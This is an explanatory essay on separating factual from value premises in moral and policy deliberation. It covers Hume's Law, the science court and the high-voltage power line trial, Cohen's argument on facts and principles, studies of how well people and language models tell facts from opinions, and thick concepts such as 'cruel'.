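# Separating Factual from Value Premises in Structured Moral Deliberation

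## What the separation rule says and why it was proposed

The separation rule requires people who disagree about a moral or policy question to settle its factual and value parts separately, at different steps, through different groups of people, or both. Many procedures use it. Members of a citizens' assembly (a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations) hear and question witnesses before they weigh the options. Policy analysts take ratings from experts and priorities from the officials who have to decide. Clinical ethics meetings in hospitals have a round for the facts of the case.

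Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, illustrated the rule with a proposed nuclear power plant in a chapter he wrote with Marino and Becker, *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (1981). One question is how many cancers a year the plant's radiation would cause among the people exposed to it. Another is how many cancers a year a society should accept in exchange for the electricity. Epidemiologists can make progress on the first question if they have decent data, but epidemiology can't answer the second.

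Suppose two neighbours disagree about the plant. They may agree that it would cause about two cancers a year but disagree about whether that is tolerable. Or they may agree that two would be tolerable and five would not, but disagree about which number is right. The two disputes look the same to an outsider, who sees only that one neighbour is for the plant and the other is against it. But a better study might settle the dispute over the number, and it would not settle the one over what is tolerable.

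### The form of a practical argument

An empirical premise, or factual premise, is a claim about what is, was or will be the case, and people judge it by evidence. A normative premise, or value premise, is a claim about what is good, right or more important, and evidence alone does not settle it. An argument about what to do needs at least one of each. For the plant it might run:

1. Value premise: it is acceptable to build a plant of this size if it causes no more than three cancers a year.
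2. Factual premise: this plant would cause two cancers a year.
3. Conclusion: it is acceptable to build this plant.

Without the value premise, the conclusion no longer follows. Neither "two cancers a year, so build it" nor "two cancers a year, so don't" is a valid argument. People often talk this way, mostly because the missing premise seems to them too obvious to state. The policy analyst Mills (2021), in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, gives an example from the coronavirus pandemic. Opponents of lockdowns claimed that there was no evidence that lockdowns worked, when they could have argued that lockdowns restricted liberty too much. According to Mills, both sides assumed that the science, properly used, would leave no doubt about what to do.

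The philosophical source of the separation rule is a paragraph in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Hume complained that writers on morality moved from sentences joined by "is" to sentences joined by "ought" without acknowledging the change, as if the one could be deduced from the other. He found such a deduction "altogether inconceivable". The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2017) ranks the paragraph among the most cited in the *Treatise* and calls it the most controversial. The dominant twentieth-century reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare and other philosophers call this thesis "Hume's Law". Others read Hume as saying that nobody first discovers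 what virtue and vice are by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval.

The separation rule needs only the logical thesis, whether or not Hume held it. That thesis is modest. If it is true, the argument must include a value premise, but it does not follow that values are mere feelings, that all value premises are equally good, or that anyone can assess the factual premise without using values. The reasoning also has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Francis Snare's point that, on the dominant reading, Hume assumes without argument that no purely factual statement is itself evaluative. Much of the later trouble with the separation rule comes from that assumption.

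### Labelling, sequence and division of labour

Defenders and critics of the rule often run together three demands that are worth keeping apart:

- Labelling is a logical demand: identify each premise as factual or evaluative.
- Sequence is a demand about time: deal with the facts at a different stage from the values, normally before them.
- Division of labour is a demand about people: give the facts to one group and the values to another.

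Someone thinking alone can label premises as factual or value premises without considering them in any particular order. A citizens' assembly follows a sequence without dividing the labour, because the same members hear the evidence and then weigh the options. Experts and officials can divide the labour without following a sequence by completing their parts separately at the same time, which would have worked in the well-known study of which ammunition the Denver police should use. Sequence and division of labour both require labelling, since nobody can postpone or delegate the value questions without identifying them, but labelling requires neither. A person can therefore sensibly accept labelling and reject the other two.

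The purest case of division of labour is the science court, which the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s and a presidential task force took up in 1976. Opposing experts would argue only the factual points of a policy dispute before a panel of scientist judges. *Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977) describes a court that would report on the state of the facts but neither make nor recommend decisions, which would be left to nonscientists.

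The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) gave American regulators a milder form of separation. It distinguished risk assessment, the scientific part of regulating a hazard, from risk management, the policy part, but the committee recommended no radical change in who carried out the assessments. It thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving the work to a different office would not fix.

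Mills explains why one might draw the logical line and still doubt the division of labour. He accepts the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between deciding *that* something is the case and deciding *to* do something, but he denies that it matches the division between an expert's job and everyone else's. A doctor decides that a patient has a disease, but she also decides to repeat the test or to recommend a treatment, and the patient wants her to. Non-experts, in turn, can help answer factual questions. Suppose a controlled trial finds that a new teaching method raises results on average, and a school administrator wants to know whether it will work in one particular school. Teachers and parents have part of the answer because they know the school, though they may never have read a trial. If researchers handled all the factual questions and left only the values to the locals, they would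 miss some of the relevant facts.

The requirement to settle the facts before deciding also has looser and stricter versions. Even Kantrowitz, the rule's most determined advocate, accepted in *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995) that people must sometimes act before they agree on the facts. He thought they should then work from an interim statement of the facts, while keeping the uncertainties in view and the question open.

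### Expected utility

Decision theory contains a formal version of the rule. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ p(o | A) × u(o)

Here p(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if one chooses option A, and u(o), the utility of o, is a number that measures how good that outcome is. The theory recommends the option with the highest total. Beliefs about the facts go into the probabilities, and values go into the utilities.

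An example with invented numbers shows how probabilities and values can affect a decision separately. Suppose the plant has a 90% chance of causing one cancer a year and a 10% chance of causing ten, and that not building it scores zero. Anna values the electricity at 50 and counts each yearly cancer as −10. Her total is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−50) = 31, so she builds. Ben also values the electricity at 50 but counts each yearly cancer as −30. His total is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−250) = −7, so he does not build, though he and Anna agree on every probability. If a new study then halves the chance of the bad outcome to 5%, Ben's total rises to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (−250) = 6.5 and he changes his mind about the plant, though his values have not changed. The formula separates the two this cleanly because someone has already chosen which outcomes to list, in this case including cancers but leaving out radioactive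 waste.

### The reasons people gave for it

The American proposals of the 1970s responded to a practical problem. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalled that the *New York Times* would carry an advertisement one day naming hundreds of scientists who opposed nuclear power, and another day one naming hundreds who favoured it. Readers could learn almost nothing from these advertisements, because they couldn't tell whether the scientists disagreed about what radiation does to people or about how much risk is worth running. Separating the two questions would at least show where the disagreement lay.

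Mazur had some evidence that separating factual from value premises can clear up misunderstandings between experts. He acted as go-between for scientists who disagreed about the health effects of high-voltage power lines. They had testified at the same hearings but had virtually no direct contact in about three years of controversy. Once they exchanged statements point by point, one side found that it had misunderstood what the other believed. Mazur reported that the most useful products of this and a few similar exercises were a list of the relevant factual statements that both sides accepted and a shorter list of those they still disputed. These were small trials, several of them in university seminars, and the people who ran them had helped to invent the procedure. They also provide little evidence about whether policy gets any better afterwards.

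A further reason for the rule is that technical knowledge does not give anyone a larger say in what risks other people should live with. Mazur wrote in his original 1973 proposal that scientific judges might be well qualified to say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but that they had "no special wisdom or moral prerogative" about how many cancers their society should accept. If a panel of experts announces only that a plant is "safe", it has judged both how large the risk is and whether that risk is acceptable, and the public has no way to see that it made both judgments.

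Kantrowitz worried more about influence in the opposite direction, from values to facts. He argued that whoever has the power to decide what to do will be tempted to defend the decision with slanted factual claims, especially when the audience has no first-hand knowledge. He gave the example of Trofim Lysenko, whose genetics prospered in the Soviet Union because it suited Stalin. He also thought that mixing facts and values lets officials avoid admitting that they and the public want different things, because they can make the facts seem to favour their policy. He proposed separating the power to state the facts from the power to decide what to do.

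This is a good argument, but the examples in Kantrowitz's own essay fit his hopes rather well, which is what he was warning against. He was an avowed optimist about technology, and apart from Lysenko, nearly all his modern offenders are people who warned about the harms of growth or technology, including scientists and politicians who raised the alarm about global warming.

The last reason is that people with different values, such as Anna and Ben, can use the same epidemiological evidence. In the chapter with Marino and Becker, Mazur conceded that a report on the facts would probably not move the committed adversaries, who are fighting mainly over political goals. He was thinking of people who had interests at stake but had not yet taken a side. He expected previously uninvolved people to join the opposition to fluoridated water if a credible body found real grounds to doubt its safety.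 He also expected support to shift towards power lines if such a body found that the technical objections to them had no basis.

### How clean the split has to be, and the main objections

None of these reasons requires a perfect separation, and the advocates did not claim that one was possible. Mazur required only that blatant values be removed from the factual statements. Values could stay if all the contending groups shared them or if they were too subtle to affect a practical decision. Kantrowitz said that "you can better separate facts and values if you try", and added that the decision to try is itself a value judgement. The weakness in Mazur's standard is that it depends on who counts as a contending group. The experts in a deliberation may all share an assumption that people outside it would reject, and nobody taking part is well placed to notice it.

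Critics have attacked each of the demands. Some philosophers object to labelling on the ground that thick concepts such as "cruel" and "exploitative" describe and evaluate at once, so many claims are neither purely factual nor purely evaluative. Others object to the sequence, arguing that people must know what they care about before they can tell which facts to look for. The US government made a related point in 1993 when it dismissed the science court, saying that even defining the problem is often subjective and political. Critics of leaving the facts to value-free experts cite the problem of inductive risk, which is that how much evidence is enough to accept a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is the classic statement of this problem. There is also a logical objection that groups can reach one decision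 by voting on the premises and the opposite decision by voting directly on the conclusion. Psychologists object that people tend to believe the facts that suit their values, however carefully a procedure keeps the two apart.

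## Splitting a dispute into factual and value questions

People seldom state their factual and value premises separately. Villagers who object to a nearby power line, for example, give a reason that combines a claim about the world with a claim about what matters. Somebody has to separate the two claims before a group can consider each one. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a line of questioning that separates them in one person's position. The designers of the science court had to separate them in a dispute between two hostile sides, so they gave the job to a referee.

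### Asking why a fact matters

Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argued that if any of a person's moral principles rest on facts, then at least one of her principles rests on no fact at all. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, quotes his three premises, which come to this:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which a person would go on holding if she stopped believing the fact.
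3. The explanations do not go on forever.

The series can't end with a fact, because someone could always ask why that fact mattered. So it ends with a principle that rests on no fact. According to Ronzoni and Valentini's *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, Cohen had two reasons for denying that the explanations could go on forever. Few people believe that there are infinitely many principles, and someone who could never finish explaining her principle would not really know why she held it. To support premise 2, Cohen challenged anyone who doubted it to produce a satisfying explanation that involved no further principle.

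His own example is about promises. Written as questions and answers, it runs:

- We should keep our promises. Why?
- Because people can safely pursue their projects only if others keep promises. Why does that matter?
- Because we should help people to pursue their projects. Why?
- Because people can be happy only if they can pursue projects of their own. Why does that matter?
- Because we should promote people's happiness.

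The answers alternate between principles and facts. To check that a principle really is more basic than the fact before it, one asks whether the speaker would still accept the principle if the fact were false. Someone who thinks we should help people with their projects will think so whether or not promises have anything to do with it. (The claim about happiness is less plainly factual than the claim about promises, since what counts as happiness is partly a question of value.)

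The same check is useful in a policy dispute. Suppose a villager opposes a power line because its electric and magnetic fields would make children ill. When asked why that matters, she says that nobody should make children ill to get cheaper electricity. Researchers can study whether the fields cause illness, and the village can debate the principle. Someone then asks whether she would accept the line if the fields turned out to be harmless. She might say no, because the company is taking farmers' land against their will. That is a separate argument with its own factual and value premises, and studying the fields won't resolve it.

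### What the replies to Cohen leave standing

Cohen was mainly arguing against John Rawls, who wrote *A Theory of Justice* and thought that even the most basic principles of justice depend on general facts about human life. Many of the replies to Cohen defend Rawls, but several also bear on whether the questioning is useful as a procedure.

Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, objects that anyone can turn a fact-based principle into a fact-free one by moving the fact into an "if" clause. "If people need others to keep promises, keep your promises" rests on no fact, but it also explains nothing. Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, similarly distinguishes principles that mention facts in their content from principles that apply only if certain facts hold, and he thinks Cohen would probably accept basic principles that mention facts. Kofman's objection is fair if the aim is to explain morality.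 But a deliberating group has a more modest aim, and the "if" clause is useful for it because it shows everyone which finding would change the speaker's mind.

Readers of Bertram's post compared Cohen's argument to Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise won't accept a conclusion until Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows, and it can repeat the demand forever. In a passage that Bertram quotes, Cohen answers that he is asking why a fact is a reason, not asking for extra premises to make an argument valid. His question no longer applies once the answer is a principle that rests on no fact.

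Another worry is that people justify principles partly by adjusting them to fit particular judgments they are sure of, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, argues that Cohen leaves no room for this, although our most secure moral judgments depend on many assumed facts. Cohen himself found it "bewildering" to say what principles we would affirm for beings like us who lived for only twenty-four hours. The philosopher Tom Hurka replied under Mandle's post that Cohen was describing what makes principles true, not how people discover them. Similarly, gravity explains why a ball falls, though we learn about gravity by watching things fall. Mandle was not fully persuaded, because Cohen had written in a footnote that factual beliefs should play no part in developing a moral theory.

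Whoever is right about Cohen, the principle at the end of the chain need not be the one people are surest of. The villager may be much more certain that seizing her neighbour's farm is wrong than she is of any general principle about property. If her general principle turned out to permit the seizure, she could reasonably give up the principle. *Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* goes further, claiming that every moral principle belongs to a web of beliefs that includes factual ones, so there are no fact-free principles.

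Facts about what is possible cause another difficulty. *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics* (Rossi, 2015) discusses David Miller's objection that a principle such as "respect people's will" presupposes that people have wills. Cohen answered that this fact gives us no more reason to respect people's wills than to frustrate them, so it can't be a reason for the principle. He treated "ought implies can" similarly, arguing that someone who drops a principle only because nobody can follow it still believes that people ought to follow it if they can.

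Rossi concedes that true fact-free principles exist but thinks they do too little to settle how we should judge actual political situations. This is a problem for anyone deciding where to put a power line, since "promote people's happiness" is compatible with almost any route. Asking "why?" may also fail to reveal the factual assumptions behind a principle. A villager who says that the company ought to bury the cables may never have asked whether burying a line of that voltage is possible.

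Ronzoni and Valentini argue that the chain can end with a principle about method. Their example is that theorists ought not to start from assumptions that no one can plausibly claim to know are true. Such a principle rests on no fact, but it doesn't directly tell anyone how to act. Similarly, in an ordinary dispute, a villager may say that the line should go wherever a fair vote puts it. She may have no view about how much illness is worth how much electricity, and further questions won't produce one.

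The question "why does that fact matter?" is still useful even if Cohen was wrong about where the answers end. A group does not have to keep asking until it reaches an ultimate principle. It can stop at a principle that everyone shares, because any remaining disagreement on that line of argument is factual, or at a principle they dispute, because it has then found a disagreement about values.

### Wordings that no evidence can refute

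Cohen's question works on people who are willing to answer it, but the referee in a science court has to deal with opponents who want to win. The referee collects factual statements and supporting documents from both sides, identifies the statements both accept, and tries to mediate the rest. In the chapter with Marino and Becker, Mazur expected much of this mediation to be about wording, because adversaries can phrase a claim so that it looks factual but is almost impossible for the other side to disprove. The wordings below come from his examples and from the power line dispute he later studied.

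| Wording | Why it is hard to refute | What would make it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Apple juice "has harmful effects" | Opponents would have to rule out every form of illness and death | Name the effect and the dose |
| Radiation "probably" increases all forms of cancer | Nobody has said how probable "probably" is | Give a rate or a range |
| Supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent" | Any reduction above zero fits | Give a lower limit as well |
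| There was enough evidence for "probable cause" | The phrase comes from law and sets no scientific standard | State the claim about ozone itself |
| Exposed people will differ in growth, "e.g., height, weight" | If height and weight do not differ, the claimant can propose other measures | List all the measures in advance |

A panel could do harm by handling a statement like the apple juice claim honestly. The judges could say only that they had found none of the ill effects anyone had looked for. They could not reject the claim outright, so the public might read their report as casting doubt on the safety of apple juice.

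Precise wording can mislead too. Suppose the claim is that people exposed to a given dose of radiation will have "significantly" more colon cancers. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If that probability were 6%, the judges would technically have to rule against the claim, even though the result would suggest that the radiation did cause cancers.

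Mazur thought that adversaries usually choose these wordings under pressure, not as a trick. An expert who opposes an established position with few resources tends to state his view in a way that exposes it to as little criticism as possible.

### The trial on high-voltage power lines

Mazur tried out the referee's role when he acted as go-between in the power line dispute. Citizens' groups in upstate New York and Minnesota were fighting the construction of very high-voltage transmission lines. They feared that the lines' extremely low-frequency fields were dangerous. They also objected that the utility companies were forcing farmers to sell rights-of-way, and that the lines would encourage the building of nuclear plants. In Minnesota, protesters had clashed violently with the national guardsmen protecting the construction sites.

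The leading technical critics were Andrew Marino and Robert Becker of the Veterans Administration hospital in Syracuse. On the other side were four experts who had argued, in hearings and in print, that the fields were not hazardous. Mazur wrote to each expert as a nonpartisan and asked for help in drawing up and criticising a list of the disputed facts. Most of them answered, some after reminders, but only Marino and Becker produced a list. It made three claims:

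1. Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people exposed to them.
2. The fields of high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects.
3. No effect that is likely to occur can be shown to be nonhazardous.

Most of the experts on the other side called these claims vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and nobody had defined "likely." To refute the claim that the fields *can* cause effects, the experts would have had to prove that the fields cannot. To answer the last claim, they would have had to prove that no hazard existed.

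Mazur passed the criticisms on, and Marino and Becker rewrote the list. The new version covered people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design. It stated that they would be more likely than an unexposed control group to show differences in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and psychological behaviour. Each category had indicators, such as blood pressure and the rate of stress-related disease for stress, and reaction time and short-term memory for behaviour. An opponent could now refute the claim by comparing the two populations and finding no differences beyond what chance would produce.

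Three of the four experts replied to the revised list. Two found it specific enough to disagree with. The third still thought it "almost impossible to judge", and suggested that Marino and Becker specify the field strength and length of exposure more exactly and give a complete list of indicators. His criticism was fair, and the revised claims have another weakness that the chapter does not mention. They are about differences, and a difference in growth or reaction time may or may not be harmful. If a study had confirmed one, the two sides could then have argued about whether it mattered.

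Marino and Becker had misunderstood the other side. They believed that one of the four experts thought it impossible for low-intensity fields to have any biological effects, but he told Mazur that he held no such view. Partly because of this mistake, their first list opened with the irrefutable claim that such effects were possible.

After that the procedure stopped. The experts who thought the lines safe did not want to debate the disputed facts or take part in a science court. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". Another said that a debate might give Marino's arguments undeserved credence. A further objection was that an untested court might contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences and so affect the nation's electricity supply. This last objection concerns the consequences of holding a court and has no bearing on whether the fields are harmful.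 Mazur concluded that a side that expects to lose ground in a debate has little reason to join one.

Two of the three people who reported this trial were parties to the dispute. Mazur wrote that he acted independently of Marino and Becker during the exercise and that the three decided to publish together afterwards. But none of the opposing experts was a co-author, and in the report one side improves its claims while the other refuses to debate. The trial was also a single case with six experts. It is decent evidence that a patient referee can get hostile experts to produce clearer factual claims by post, but it gives no reason to expect that they will then settle those claims.

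### Whether people can tell factual claims from opinions

Many deliberations have no referee, so the participants have to recognise factual claims for themselves. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to classify ten short political statements as either statements of fact, meaning ones that evidence could prove or disprove, or statements of opinion. On average they classified 69.3% correctly. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 YouGov survey of about 2,500 people that used the same ten statements and two new ones. The average was 64.6% correct on Pew's ten and 59.9% on all twelve.

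These scores are worse than they look, because someone who guessed every time would get about 50%. In 2019, 45.7% of respondents did no better. Mettler and Mondak counted only improvement over guessing as accuracy. They attributed 26.9% of performance to accuracy, 28.5% to errors that favoured the respondent's own party and 44.6% to other errors. Respondents with more education and political knowledge made fewer of the other errors but barely fewer partisan ones.

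People did worst on the statement that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. It is a false factual claim, but only 26% called it a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many respondents thought something like "that's wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion". In a deliberation this mistake would matter a good deal, because a group that treats a false factual claim as an opinion would see no need to check it.

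Some of the errors may reflect flaws in the test. The answer key classes as opinions both "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" and the statement that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy". But how much government wastes and how a higher minimum wage affects employment are partly empirical questions. Someone who answered "fact" may have noticed the factual part of a mixed claim. Mettler and Mondak concede that one of their own factual items, that the armed group ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017, was a borderline case.

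Europeans also have this difficulty. *That's just, like, your opinion* reports a survey in ten European countries that asked people to sort six statements about the European Union into factual statements and opinions. Respondents had considerable trouble with both kinds, and their existing judgments affected how accurately they sorted.

### Whether language models can do it

In the CheckThat! 2025 competition, teams built systems for a similar task, labelling sentences from news articles as objective or subjective. The organisers scored them by macro F1, which averages performance on the two labels and is 1 for a perfect system. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that is now well out of date, on English sentences. It scored 0.54 with a basic instruction, 0.66 with a prompt based on the human labellers' guidelines,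 and 0.76 with six labelled examples added to that prompt. In the final competition, the team's combination of several models scored 0.81 in Italian and 0.69 in Arabic, where the team thought the human labels were inconsistent.

Most of the gain in English came from showing the model how the labellers used the two words, so the score partly measures knowledge of a convention. That convention differs from the one the separation rule needs. Under the guidelines quoted in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a third party's reported opinion counts as objective, so a sentence reporting that a minister considers a policy unjust would be objective, even though the dispute is about whether she is right. Predictions are also labelled inconsistently. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) lists "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month" as objective, whereas Pew treated a prediction about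 terrorism as a borderline case. Policy disputes contain many predictions, which count here as factual premises, however uncertain they are.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer factual and value questions differently. The researchers wrote 697 scenarios with the help of a language model. Each presents two people with identical qualifications but different demographic traits, such as two applicants for one job interview. They asked six models who was *likely* to be picked and who *should* be picked. The paper's separation score measures how much more often a model treats the two people equally on the "should" question than on the "likely" question.

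Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52, so they often predicted discrimination without recommending it. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, but some of the "should" questions told the model to choose one person. Without that instruction it scored +0.02, so it hardly distinguished the two questions. The scores are also sensitive to wording, since removing a single word from a simplified version of the prompts could move a model's average by as much as 0.46 and change the ranking. The Amazon researchers acknowledge that equal treatment is a contested answer to the "should" question, since some theories of justice favour the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal.

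Spotting a missing value premise is closer to what a referee does. In the debates between language models described in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), one model could object that another had derived an "ought" from an "is", and an adjudicator upheld the objection in nearly every case. In one debate, the defending model had supplied the missing premise, that norms are justified if they fit an essential structure of lived experience, but had not defended it. The models could evidently spot missing value premises, but an objection that nearly always succeeds does little to help a group tell which of its arguments are worse than others.

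### What a sorting score misses

A good sorting score would show that a person or model can label ready-made sentences correctly, but the difficult claims in a live dispute usually need splitting. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used a model to sort online posts into claims of fact, value and policy, with one label per post. That may be good enough for comparing topics, but a post in favour of a policy normally has both factual and value premises, and the label "policy" doesn't identify them. Thick concepts such as "exploitative" make the splitting harder still.

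Correctly labeling a claim as factual doesn't show that it is true. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions (2025)* found that GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, reached the correct fact-checking verdict on 65% of factual claims and 79% of claims phrased as opinions.

Classifying a claim as factual doesn't show that anyone could test it. Marino and Becker's first statement was that the fields can cause biological effects in people. In a survey like Pew's, most respondents would presumably call this a statement of fact, and that answer would probably be marked correct. It became clear that no study could refute the statement only after criticism from opposing experts, who knew what a study of the fields would involve.

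## Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Suppose a panel of citizens has to advise on whether farmers may keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow for the animals to turn round in, and someone asks whether the practice is cruel. Under the separation rule, veterinary experts answer factual questions and the panel answers value questions. This question seems to be both, because calling the crates cruel condemns them but also requires knowing what they do to the sows. A referee can't easily reword the claim in neutral terms, as one might replace "harmful effects" with the rate of a named illness, because people who think the crates are cruel may feel that any neutral substitute leaves out what they meant.

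Philosophers call concepts of this kind thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick terms such as "cruel", "selfish" and "generous" with thin ones such as "good", "wrong" and "ought". Calling an act bad tells us almost nothing about what happened, whereas calling it selfish normally condemns it and also tells us that the person put herself before others. People use thick terms in many moral disputes, so the separation rule would be of little use if it failed for all such terms.

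### The case against splitting them

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought the world guides the use of these concepts, because a person can apply "coward" rightly or wrongly, and people who have learned the word can agree on whether it fits a new case. He also thought the concepts guide action, because the fact that something would be cowardly is often a reason not to do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) quotes his view that this combination is "enough to refute the simplest oppositions of fact and value".

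Philippa Foot had already used a thick term to attack Hume's Law. She argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a man caused offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that he was rude. Calling him rude also condemns him, so a factual premise seems to lead to an evaluative conclusion without a value premise. If "cruel" worked in the same way, the vets could prove that the crates were cruel without any value premise from the panel.

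The usual reply, which goes back to R. M. Hare, is to run the same inference with a word that many people dislike, for example, "This act is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a way." Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" will accept the first step and refuse the last, without seeming to contradict herself. Foot answered that an act may be lewd whether or not anyone is willing to say so, just as a dried plum is still a prune even if someone dislikes the word "prune". But the usual reply is good enough for the separation rule, because even if the display is lewd, someone still has to decide whether being an overt sexual display counts against an act, and that is a value premise.

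John McDowell's argument, published in 1981, is more difficult to answer. He was attacking non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes and not beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out roughly like this:

1. Suppose one could disentangle a thick concept into an attitude and a neutral description that fits exactly the same things. Then an outsider could learn which things the concept applies to without understanding what the attitude is about.
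2. No outsider could do that.
3. So one can't disentangle the concept in this way.

The word "chaste" shows why people find the second premise plausible. An observer who doesn't understand a community's sexual morality hears its members call some people chaste and others not, and she writes down everything she can see about each case. McDowell thought that she still couldn't predict whether the members would apply the word in a new case that differed from the old ones in several ways.

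McDowell said explicitly that an outsider need not share a community's admiration to use its concept, though people sometimes report him as claiming that she must. The outsider in his argument has trouble because she has not tried to understand that admiration. Williams agreed that an insightful observer could predict how a concept would be used without holding the values, provided that she grasped its evaluative point in imagination. An atheist can learn what believers will call blasphemous, but he has to find out what they hold sacred. For the division of labour, this means that if McDowell is right, experts could still report what a community would call cruel, but not by taking measurements while ignoring what the community cares about.

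In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam argued that fact and value are entangled in words like "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher very cruel has criticised him and does not need to add that he is a bad teacher. But when a historian writes that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion, the word helps to explain what happened. Putnam also doubted that any neutral phrase would cover the same cases as "cruel". "Causing great suffering" does not, because surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics but were not normally cruel. And someone who corrupts a gifted young person to ruin her talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam accepted that it is often useful to distinguish facts from values, but denied that every claim must be purely one or the other.

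### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Almost everyone accepts that some words mix description and evaluation. This is only a nuisance for the separation rule, since somebody has to unpack these thick words before a group divides its questions. The stronger claim that nobody can separate the two would be a far worse problem, because groups then couldn't label premises as factual or evaluative for a large part of moral language.

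In *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, Millgram (1995) complained that philosophers kept invoking an argument from thick concepts against the distinction when nobody had made one. Hare had pointed out that one can say "courageous" in a tone of voice that removes the praise. Millgram adapted this device by adding a star to the word, so that "courageous\*" picks out whatever "courageous" describes, without the approval. He admitted that this looked suspicious, but he thought that anyone who uses thick concepts to reject the distinction has to explain what is wrong with the starred word.

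One might object that we understand the starred word only through the original. Millgram answered that a word can come from another without depending on it for its meaning. Programmers, for example, learn what "debugging" is without thinking about insects. The critic needs to show that nobody could grasp "courageous\*" without first grasping "courageous" as a term of praise, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

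He also doubted that much would follow if people did need a certain evaluative outlook to notice certain facts. People need a liver to notice facts too, but facts and livers are still distinct. Nobody can define "cruel" in neutral words, but this does not prove much either. Hardly any ordinary words have definitions of that kind, because people did not introduce or learn them by definition, so we should expect attempts to define them to fail whether or not values are involved.

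Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, is more sympathetic to the strong conclusion, but she also thinks that McDowell's argument fails as a general objection to splitting thick concepts. She argues that anyone who believes in the unbreakable mixture must accept that the things an evaluative concept applies to, even a thin one, need have nothing in common that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. This commits them to a radical form of particularism, on which morality does not consist of general principles. A panel member who says "you can't separate the facts from the values in a word like cruel" has probably not accepted so strong a view.

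The panel could still do its work even if the strong conclusion is true, for another, simpler reason. McDowell's argument concerns whether a neutral description could match a thick concept everywhere, including in cases nobody has thought of yet, but the panel has only one practice to consider. Its members can list what makes some of them call the crates "cruel", such as the length of the confinement and the sows' distress, and then argue about whether those things are bad enough to forbid. Their list doesn't also have to work for surgeons or kings. The argument is a much bigger problem for a regulator who has to write a rule against cruelty in neutral terms and apply it for the next thirty years.

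### What the theories imply for the panel

The best-known way to separate the two elements is the two-component analysis, on which a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation. The analysis must also connect them, since, as Roberts explains, calling a remark tactful implies that it was good *because* it had certain features. On a simple analysis of "cruel", then, a practice is cruel if it causes serious suffering and is bad for that reason. The vets would report on the suffering and the panel would say whether it makes the practice bad, which would fit the separation rule perfectly.

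But Putnam's surgeon example refutes this analysis, or at least shows that it is incomplete. The natural repair is to say that cruel practices cause serious suffering *without sufficient need*. The vets can report how much distress the crates cause and how often sows injure one another when farmers keep them in groups instead. But the panel, not the vets, has to judge whether the need to prevent those injuries is sufficient to justify the distress. In the repaired analysis, evaluation is needed both to condemn cruel practices and to help decide which practices count as cruel.

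This is also the best defence against McDowell. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument works only against theories on which the descriptive part alone settles what the concept applies to. If the evaluative part helps to settle it, an outsider who ignores the evaluation will make mistakes even though the concept has two parts. So the two-component analysis can survive, but on this version the vets should not use the word "cruel" in their report.

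Pekka Väyrynen argues instead, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), that people convey an evaluation when they use a thick word, but that the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning. Similarly, someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" normally conveys that she left a few, though "some" doesn't mean "not all". Part of his case comes from thick words that people object to, such as "lewd". Someone who rejects the morality behind the word doesn't want to say that a show is lewd or that it isn't. If condemnation were part of the word's meaning, she could comfortably say that the show isn't lewd.

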